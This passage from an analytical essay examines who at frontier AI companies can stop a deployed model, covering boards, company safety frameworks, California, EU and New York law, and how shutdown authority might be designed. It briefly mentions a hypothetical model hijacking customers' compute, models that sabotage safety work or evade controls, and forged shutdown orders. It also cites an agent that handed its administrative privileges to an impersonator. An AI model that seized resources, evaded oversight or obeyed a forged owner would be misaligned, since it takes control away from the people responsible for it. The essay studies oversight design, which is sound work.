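|---|---|---|---|
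| Meta | Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Yes, formally | Elect a new board |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk, about 82.4% after the share sale | No, unless Class B holders agree | Remove a majority of the directors |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, 52.7% together | Yes | Elect a new board, if both founders agree |

Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose and remove most of the company's directors, so the founders cannot elect a friendlier majority on their own.

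Founder control could also make a withdrawal easier. Meta's board defends the company's share structure by saying it lets directors and management focus on the long term. Musk likewise told *The Economist* that he wanted to keep control of SpaceX so he could plan five to ten years ahead, Webull reports. A founder who became convinced that a model was dangerous could shut it down without worrying that investors would replace him. But the public would depend on one person's judgment, and the directors could do little if they thought he was wrong.

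### What makes directors hesitate

A board cannot overrule a decision it has not heard about. OpenAI's former directors were unusually interested in safety, yet they said they learned of important events from Twitter and a hallway conversation. Directors who do get a report still depend on management to explain it. If the chief executive's staff say a new filter has reduced the risk by 95%, few outside directors could check the figure themselves. They could hire independent experts, but would have to decide what to do about the model in the meantime.

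Most directors also have demanding jobs elsewhere. Meta's 2026 nominees included the chief executives of Stripe, DoorDash and the Ultimate Fighting Championship, and the chief financial officer of eBay. They are used to difficult decisions but have little time to follow a disputed test result over several days, while a chief executive can study it full time with a large staff.

Directors' pay gives them some reason to protect the share price. Alphabet normally pays its outside directors $75,000 a year in cash and $350,000 in stock, and each must eventually hold at least $1 million of its shares, according to Alphabet (2026). If withdrawing a model reduced the share price by 5%, a director with the minimum holding would lose $50,000 on paper, which is probably not enough to persuade a wealthy director to ignore a serious danger.

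The founders have far more money at stake than the other directors. If Meta's share price fell by $10, Zuckerberg's Class B holding would lose about $3.4 billion in value, while a director with 1,400 shares would lose $14,000. That director probably cares more about Zuckerberg's good opinion than about the share price, because Zuckerberg's votes determine whether the director keeps the seat.

Some directors have other ties to management. Dina Powell McCormick left Meta's board in December 2025 and now helps lead two parts of its business. A director who might want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive, though there is nothing improper about taking such a job. SpaceX warns investors that some of its directors may have conflicts of interest because they also work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards. Because SpaceX has a controlling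 shareholder, it doesn't need a majority of independent directors, although its audit committee must be independent.

Employees influence directors even without a vote. In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors held no shares, but many employees did, and those employees could leave. A board that expects half the company's researchers to resign may keep a model running even if every director would rather withdraw it. Employees can also help a board enforce a withdrawal. A chief executive would find it much harder to defy the board if the safety staff publicly supported the withdrawal and the engineers refused to restore the model.

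### How much does legal protection help?

Directors with a duty to a mission can defend putting it ahead of profits. OpenAI's commercial directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. If they accepted a large loss to protect the public, investors would have little basis for claiming that they should have put revenue first.

Directors without such a mission have considerable protection too. Under the Texas law that governs SpaceX, courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must hold at least 3% of it, worth about $53 billion at the price of the initial share sale. They must also prove serious wrongdoing, such as fraud or a knowing violation of the law. These rules would largely protect a board that suspended Grok after reading a worrying report and, as in Delaware, one that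 did nothing.

The legal protection is most useful to a director who wants to act but has heard from the company's lawyers that investors might sue. It can quickly settle that concern, but it doesn't help the director judge whether the model is dangerous. Directors who share a mission to protect humanity can also disagree about what it requires. One might sincerely believe that a costly withdrawal would send customers and researchers to a less careful competitor.

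OpenAI's directors in 2023 had about as much legal protection as a board can have. Their duty was to a charitable mission, and WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their discretion. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to collapse could be consistent with the mission. The employees thought the board was damaging the mission, and they could take jobs elsewhere.

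## What holds a company to its own rules on stopping?

A frontier AI company writes its own safety framework, decides what the wording means and can usually change it. OpenAI's chief executive can approve changes to the Preparedness Framework, which he also applies, while Anthropic's chief executive needs his board's approval to change his company's framework. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break the frameworks they publish, but each developer chooses what to promise. No law in California, New York or the EU requires a company to name a person with the power to withdraw a model.

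### Who can rewrite the rules?

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can approve a change even if the trust advises against it. So the two executives who decide whether a model stays in service also draft the rules for that decision, but they need the board's approval to adopt them.

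OpenAI leaves more of the process to management. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. As with recommendations about models, Sam Altman or his designate then makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's lawyers run a separate procedure for its second document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

| Document | Who proposes changes | Who decides | What directors do |
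|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | Chief executive and RSO | The board | Approve changes, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not stated; the SAG reviews proposals | Chief executive or a designate | May reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The SAG, executive leadership or any of five senior officers | Not stated; the legal department oversees the process | Receive material updates "for oversight" |

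Anthropic has the more demanding procedure but changes its rules far more often. It published five versions of them between February and July 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two revised thresholds among the recent changes, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's only commitments to delay a model apply once the model can automate AI research, so if the company moves that threshold, it also changes when it has to delay. Other amendments have strengthened outside scrutiny, such as one in April that let the trustees request reviews.

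A company can weaken its rules by neglecting them as well as by amending them. OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but has apparently not amended it since April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. By then it was too late to set safeguards for Astra in advance.

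### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI can also lower its requirements without amending the framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

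Suppose OpenAI requires a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests about biology, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 80%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 85% and still be more protective than the rival, provided it met the other conditions. The exception also covers models already deployed. If the filter on a live OpenAI model had slipped to 90%, the rival's release could bring that model back within the rules without anyone repairing the filter.

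The reasoning is similar to the marginal risk analysis that Anthropic allows, but the two companies put different checks on it. Anthropic needs explicit approval from its board and the Trust when the argument plays a major role. OpenAI needs no extra approval but must tell the public. Altman might well be more reluctant to do that than to ask his board for approval. OpenAI is not known to have used the exception.

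### Does a rule bind a company that can change it?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, explains in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he wanted them to act as "forcing functions". If a company says it can't safely train a model with a certain ability until certain protections exist, its staff should hurry to build them. This works only if the staff expect the company to keep its word, because engineers who think their managers will rewrite the rule just before a launch have little reason to hurry.

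Readers who commented on *responsible scaling policy v3* disagreed about how much the early policies had promised. An early description of such commitments said developers would delay deployment or development "if needed", with no stated exception for cases where competitors carried on. It also discussed escape clauses. A company could therefore tell the public it would stop, and later argue it had never promised to stop alone.

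The best argument for flexibility is that a company will probably break a rule it can't accept. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. An honest weak promise is useful because it lets customers and governments know not to rely on the company, but it doesn't take a dangerous model offline.

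A rule that the company can amend still has some force, because management has to propose and explain the change, and at Anthropic persuade the directors. That takes time and may embarrass everyone involved. The protection is greatest when the rule is specific, since a company seldom needs to amend a loose one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't generally specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

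Companies also stop when no rule requires it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He lists Anthropic's voluntary actions alongside his proposals for legislation, and writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic is willing, but it covers new releases rather than models already in service, and a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

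### What California's law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) turns some of these promises into legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to large frontier developers, those that train models with enormous amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

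The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous abilities, reviews its safeguards before deployment and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which is the Act's main requirement about who is responsible for what. A company can meet this requirement by describing a committee or a procedure, without naming anyone or giving anyone the power to withdraw a model.

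An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer. It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the models they controlled, and to make senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. For example, a framework might require the company to suspend a model if its filter misses more than 5% of dangerous requests. If the company found on March 1 that the filter misses 8%, it could raise the limit to 10% that afternoon, leave the model running and publish its reasons by March 31. The state's attorney general might object to the timing, but the Act doesn't require advance notice or anyone's consent.

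Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that the law ensures companies can't abandon their safety practices "quietly". This is a fair description of the law, which still lets a company abandon them openly.

### The EU code and New York's law

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about who is responsible. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define responsibility for systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models) "across all levels of the organisation". They must assign four tasks: overseeing how the company handles the risk, managing the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate.

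The code suggests that executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research or product, manage the risk, including the response to serious incidents. They would know the model well and could probably get it taken down quickly, but they may also have launched it. The code also suggests that a different executive, without those business duties, handle support and monitoring, but it doesn't require that executive to have a veto.

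The code commits the company as a whole to withdraw a model where necessary, but doesn't specify who must give the order. EU regulators may know more than the public about who that would be. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a longer safety framework, which may identify people the summary leaves out.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a compliant document might look like. It marks which passages come from the EU code and which from SB 53, and includes a section on assigning responsibility. But METR wrote that it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a company could copy it carefully and still have inadequate protections.

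New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to the California law. The amended law relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and does not appear to require companies to name someone who can withdraw a model.

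| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code | Fines for providers of general-purpose models possible since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
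| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York's attorney general |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A public finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than a $1 million fine. The EU's fines are large enough to affect a decision. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, whoever has that power inside the company, and fine the provider if it doesn't comply.

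### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the company's first to reach the High level for cyber risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards protect against misalignment, such as a model sabotaging safety work.

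OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested the model lacked this ability, and the SAG's experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

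The wording of the Preparedness Framework mostly supports the critics. Its table on cyber risk mentions long-range autonomy only when describing the danger. The separate list of required safeguards calls for protection against misalignment in any "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model, with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI has a better argument from the rule's purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to evade its controls. The requirement also applies to use inside the company, so the public release alone might not have broken it. The critics would need to show that OpenAI's own staff were using the model on a large scale.

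OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the company was claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had not followed or updated its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems reasonable, because a company that interprets its own rule on launch day has an obvious interest in finding that the rule allows the launch.

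California's attorney general could ask a court to settle the question. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked, and no finding, settlement or penalty is publicly known.

### Why companies publish two sets of rules

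In its complaint, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. A similar complaint would be harder to bring now, because in May 2026 OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that satisfies SB 53. That newer document describes levels of cyber risk but doesn't attach the disputed safeguards to any of them.

Anthropic made the same division earlier. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. This division is sensible because, if a company could be fined for missing any goal it published, its lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and it would be slower to revise a policy when the evidence changed. But the promises most likely to stop a model may end up in the voluntary document, which carries no penalties.

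Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and gives four main examples. The newer document omits the duty to halt development of a Critical model. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input, whereas in the older document it commits to outside testing when a deployment warrants it and good testers are available. The older document also makes the SAG responsible for judging dangerous abilities and safeguards, and it applies more fully to models that OpenAI uses internally.

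The criticism is largely right, though the newer document is broader in some ways. In it, OpenAI includes harmful manipulation among its risks, although it had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and counts much smaller disasters as severe. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't promise to withdraw a live model on the same grounds.

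This affects the objection that OpenAI continued with Astra before it had written a Critical standard. The duty to halt is in the Preparedness Framework, so breaking it would not clearly violate SB 53's rule that a company must follow its designated framework. The attorney general might still have a case if OpenAI had misled the public about how it was managing the risk, because the ban on misleading statements isn't limited to one document.

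### Who can enforce OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general?

OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California are harder for it to change, because those officials can take it to court. Members of the public generally can't sue in their place. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices, and an attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

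The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes, including a change of control, a new mission for the public benefit corporation (PBC), or a reduction in the nonprofit's special shareholder rights. The list doesn't include changes to the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its right to approve the PBC's actions. Removing that right would break a commitment to both states, but the two organisations might be able to narrow its wording without telling the attorneys general first.

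The nonprofit could presumably enforce the contract too, since the PBC agreed to respect the committee's right. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be more likely to settle privately than sue. That might be quicker, but outsiders would know nothing about it.

In September, Not For Private Gain tried to check all 20 commitments and could rate only five as plainly "compliant". It presumed compliance with eight others, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. The committee's power to halt releases was one of the five, because of testimony from the committee's chair. That testimony became public only because Elon Musk had sued the company.

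The committee's contractual right was among the eight, although OpenAI has not confirmed that it is still in force. If the committee asked Altman to withdraw a live model and he refused, outsiders could not tell whether he had broken the unpublished contract or merely rejected advice. The attorneys general can demand to see the contract, but they would first have to learn of the disagreement.

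## How should the power to stop a model be assigned?

A sensible arrangement would let on-call staff suspend a model for a few hours on their own authority. A senior officer would then confirm or reverse the suspension, and if the model had a real fault, several people would have to agree before it returned to service. No frontier AI company is known to work this way for models its customers use. Researchers have proposed most parts of this arrangement since 2022, but have been reluctant to recommend who should hold which power.

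### The first proposals

In a 2023 paper on "deployment corrections" (measures that restrict a model after launch), O'Brien and colleagues borrowed a process from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for incidents, watch for them, respond, and then repair the damage. They say each company should write a response plan that names who may decide on each measure. They deliberately don't recommend how to divide that authority, but they ask companies to settle how much software may do by itself, how many people share the power to stop a model, and how firmly the plan binds them.

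One of the paper's hypothetical cases partly answers this question. A model starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power, and between 1 and 2 a.m. about 15% of its answers are unrelated to the questions. Once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, software cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded there was a hack. The chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep, so the team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

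Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies govern themselves, was more concerned with who checks whom. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) divides responsibility for risk between product teams, a risk and compliance team, and auditors, with further duties for the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argues for internal auditors who would tell the board whether the company's risk management works. He concedes that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practice.

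The three lines cover risk management in general and don't specify who may stop a model. Auditors probably shouldn't have that power, because they would end up auditing their own decisions. They could usefully check whether it works when others hold it, for instance by finding out how long the last suspension took and how many severe alerts staff had dismissed.

METR's example framework sets out specific roles based on Schuett's idea. A board-level committee meets at least quarterly and can take concerns to the other directors without going through the chief executive. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and may interview researchers and attend meetings. But the head of research or product still manages the response to a serious incident, as the EU's code suggests.

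### What companies have taken up

Companies now routinely use most of the milder deployment corrections. OpenAI has gone further in its research by requiring on-call staff to pause an activity unless they can rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. The EU's Code of Practice includes a version of the three lines, and Microsoft's internal auditors help oversee its framework. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found that independent checks on frontier AI were still largely limited to narrow technical areas.

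Planned withdrawals are better documented than emergency ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks for written procedures to limit use of a model, suspend a customer, retire a model version on a schedule, and end the whole service in a catastrophe. Four vendors have these procedures only in part. OpenAI, for example, emails customers before it retires a model and gives them time to switch to another, which helps in a planned retirement but not in an emergency.

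The documents Perez examines in *The Law of Stop* (2026) say little about who would stop a live model, or how. But his conclusion that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running is too sweeping. He doesn't cover xAI, whose framework provides for a temporary shutdown, and for Microsoft he uses a 2022 standard instead of the 2026 framework, in which the company promises to pause deployment.

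Perez also used two AI models to classify what happened in 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those cases, someone could have used an existing means of stopping it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the authority was missing, usually the authority. For highly autonomous systems, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

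These numbers are rough. Most of the incidents involve deepfakes, misinformation and the like, and a database of harms will miss many problems that somebody stopped early. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the two models had agreed, he changed five. But the 340 unused stops suggest that building a switch is not enough to solve the problem.

### One person to stop, several to restart

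If three officers would each independently choose to withdraw a dangerous model in eight cases out of ten, a company that lets any one of them order the withdrawal will withdraw the model more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992), compared with about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512) if all three must agree.

The single-officer rule also produces more mistaken suspensions. Suppose each of three officers has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless model to be dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is about 14% (1 − 0.95³), whereas all three would almost never make the same mistake. In practice they would read the same report and talk to each other, so the gap between requiring one officer and requiring all three would be smaller. The case for letting one officer act is that a company can usually reverse a mistaken suspension within a day or so,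 but not a catastrophe.

Restarting a model calls for more caution than stopping it, because by then somebody has found a reason to worry. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which either the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial when a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators could accept its advice or ask for more information. A careful restart can be cumbersome. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

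Aviation regulators follow a similar pattern. Perez recounts how the US grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, days after a second fatal crash and before anyone had established its cause. The grounding order set no date for the aircraft's return, and the US let it fly again only after Boeing had changed the software and pilots had new training.

Staff will be slower to suspend a model if the restart rule is so demanding that they expect the model to spend three weeks in committee. A company could avoid this by waiting until after the first investigation to decide who must approve the restart. If the alarm was false, the on-call team and one officer could restore the model the same day. If the fault was real, the safety officer, a senior engineer and someone with no stake in the product might all have to approve the repair. Contracts that guarantee customers a level of service can push a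 company to restart too soon, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend including exceptions for emergencies.

### Fixed triggers or judgement?

A trigger set in advance can stop a model faster than any person could. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Setting a trigger also means the company decides when to stop a model before anyone has a stake in the answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to remove a model from the market "as a last resort" without deciding beforehand what would lead it to do so.

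People don't reliably follow a rule just because it exists. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but according to Perez they do so only about 3% of the time. The aviation industry responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. AI companies would also need good monitoring, because thresholds depend on continuous logging, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out.

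Fixed triggers will still miss dangers that nobody foresaw. An AI agent can also gradually end up doing harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable, so no single step crosses a threshold. And people can set off a trigger on purpose. If a company suspended its model whenever users disliked more than 3% of its answers, a few thousand organised users might be able to take it offline.

It makes sense to automate mild responses and leave a full shutdown mostly to people, who should also be free to act when no threshold has been crossed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown. More of the response should be automated where a fault could spread in minutes.

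Perez describes a different kind of automatic stop, in which chips would stop working unless someone regularly renewed their authorisation. A company could apply the same idea to release approvals without special hardware. If each approval lapsed after 90 days, a safety committee that can only veto releases could withdraw a live model by declining to renew its approval. However, renewal could become a formality, or a cancelled meeting could take a model offline when nothing is wrong with it.

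### On-call staff, an officer or a committee?

On-call staff are available immediately and can see the evidence, but they may not know which hospitals or power companies depend on the model. A senior officer can weigh how stopping the model would affect those organizations, but may be unreachable or may have championed the model. A board committee is under less commercial pressure but is also less familiar with the facts.

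Speed is the main argument for starting with on-call staff. The durations in the table below are all illustrative. On-call staff decide within an hour of an alert. The executive chain takes eight hours: one to check the alert, three to reach and brief the head of security, and four to get a decision from the chief executive. The board committee needs another 40 hours to gather its members, send them papers and answer their questions. The company then either rolls the model back, which takes a day, as it did when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, or cuts off access without a replacement, which takes five hours.

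| Who decides | Time to decide | Total with a one-day rollback | Total with a five-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call staff | 1 hour | 25 hours | 6 hours |
| Executive chain | 8 hours | 32 hours | 13 hours |
| Board committee | 48 hours | 72 hours | 53 hours |

Suppose the model gives dangerous help to ten people an hour until it is stopped. With a rollback, 250 people get that help if on-call staff decide, 320 if the executives do and 720 if the committee does. Choosing on-call staff over the executives prevents only about a fifth of the harm, because the rollback itself takes most of the time. With the faster cut-off, the figures are 60, 130 and 530, so the same choice prevents more than half of the harm. Giving junior staff authority is therefore worth much more if the company also gives them a quick way to use it. They could cut off access first and leave the executives to decide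 on a rollback while the model is offline.

Timing in this example starts with an alert that somebody takes seriously. If staff miss the first signs for several weeks, none of these differences will matter much.

Perez describes a California rule that divides authority in a way AI companies could copy. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. At an AI company, any employee could ask the on-call team to suspend a model, and the team's leader could give the order.

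Whoever orders a model stopped needs to know what else to stop. An AI agent runs through a separate program, sometimes on a customer's servers, that sends the model's instructions to other services. If the company stops only the model, that program may still carry out instructions it has already received. The sequence of steps can matter too. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive that had been supplying air to a parked train's brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. An AI company's plan should therefore specify which customers to move to a backup first and who can stop an agent's unfinished tasks.

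*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which is about shutdowns by governments, describes switching off an AI system confined to data centres as relatively straightforward. That is probably true of the technical work, but a company still has to find someone with the authority to order the shutdown.

### Deputies and quorums

Suppose each senior person has a 70% chance of answering the phone within an hour at night. A committee of four that needs three members to act has about a 65% chance of reaching its quorum in that hour. If a chief executive and two deputies can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them answers is about 97%. The 70% is invented, but a quorum will be slower to reach than one person from a list of deputies under almost any realistic figure.

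O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the plan include a chain of command for when top decision-makers are unavailable. The chain should have a fixed order, so that nobody can get the answer they want by choosing which deputy to call. Staff might move to the next name after 15 minutes without a reply. If nobody answers, a suspension that on-call staff have ordered should stay in force. A committee is better suited to reviewing a long suspension or approving a restart, where a two-day delay does less harm.

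### What does a day offline cost?

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $109 million a day, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If a one-day stop would lose all of that day's revenue but prevent a 1% chance of a disaster, stopping is worth it on average when the disaster would cause more than about $10.9 billion in harm, since 1% of that is $109 million.

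| Harm the stop would avert | Chance of disaster at which stopping breaks even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | About 11% |
| $10.9 billion | 1% |
| $200 billion | About 0.05%, or one in 1,800 |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company should stop a model on quite weak evidence of harm that large. For a $1 billion incident, it would need much better evidence or a cheaper measure than a full stop. The calculation also assumes that stopping the model removes the danger completely. If stopping it only halves the chance of disaster, the harm has to be twice as large to justify the stop.

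The real loss could be much smaller than $109 million. Many customers pay by the month and would keep paying, others would use an older model for the day, and the company would save some computing costs. The loss could also be larger. If customers who account for 1% of OpenAI's revenue switched to a competitor for a year, the company would lose about $400 million, nearly four times one day's revenue. It might also owe refunds, and its customers would have losses of their own that don't appear in its accounts.

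Perez gives an example of costs that outlasted a halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Rigs left the area, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company that loses its largest customers during a long suspension might also have trouble getting them back.

A company deciding for itself whether to stop a model will undervalue the benefit of stopping it, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners share large losses through mutual insurance clubs. That would make it cheaper for a careful company to withdraw a model, provided the club had rules to stop members from taking advantage of it.

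### Protecting someone who stops a model by mistake

The calculation is very different for the engineer on duty. With a 1% chance of disaster, 99 stops out of 100 will turn out to have been unnecessary. The policy may be right, but the engineer will almost always have cost the company up to $109 million for no visible reason. An engineer who stops the model might lose a bonus or a promotion and would get little credit for preventing a disaster, while one who leaves it running will usually have nothing to explain.

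Existing protections mostly cover people who report a danger. Perez notes that California and Connecticut prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against safety employees who report certain serious risks, and METR's example framework includes a commitment not to punish anyone who shares such information with the authorities. Neither the state laws nor the framework explicitly protects an engineer who suspends a model and turns out to be wrong.

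A company could promise that protection itself. London's railway byelaws offer a reasonable test. They penalise people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who mistakes steam for smoke has a defence. Likewise, a company should judge a suspension by what the engineer knew at the time, and keep the lost revenue out of the engineer's performance review. Complete immunity would go too far, because an engineer who fears blame for a disaster and doesn't pay the $109 million might stop the model at every odd result.

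### Practice

Giving people the power to stop something does little good if they don't think to use it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a Boston-area station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, Perez reports. That response was much faster, though two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign worked.

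O'Brien and colleagues want operators to train for the most likely and most dangerous incidents, and for behaviour nobody has seen before. They note that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said preparation had reduced red tape when the company had to fix its Bing chatbot in 2023.

A company could limit how much realistic drills interrupt customers by rehearsing on a small share of its traffic, or on an old model shortly before retiring it. It should hold some drills at night without warning, because a scheduled daytime drill won't reveal whether deputies silence their phones at night.

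### False alarms, sabotage and internal politics

If many people can stop a model, some will do it by mistake and a few out of malice. Railways have dealt with this problem for more than a century. One British operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Making a stop control hard to find can also cause harm. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

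Railways also limited the damage by changing what the alarm does. Perez explains that on modern British trains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where passengers can get out safely. An AI company could let every employee raise an alarm but let only trained on-call staff suspend the model. The company would have to answer those alarms quickly. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, an employee whose alarm goes unanswered for two days may well go to a journalist.

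The shutdown process needs technical protection against sabotage. A hacker, a competitor's agent or an AI system that had learned to imitate shutdown orders could do real damage with a forged one. In one case Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company should therefore verify who is giving the order, through a system that the model can't alter. It could also require a second on-call engineer to confirm a full shutdown, while letting one engineer take milder steps alone. Requiring confirmation would delay a full shutdown by a few minutes, but it would also mean that a saboteur needed an accomplice.

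Internal politics is harder to prevent, because a manager who suspends a rival team's model may have a plausible reason. If an on-call suspension lapsed after 12 hours unless a senior officer confirmed or reversed it, nobody could use it to keep a colleague's product off the market for long. But the model should stay offline when no officer can be reached, so the 12 hours should start only once an officer has received the evidence. The person who ordered the stop should record the reasons. Auditors could look for managers who seem to raise alarms only about other teams' models, and should look just as closely at managers who never allow a stop.
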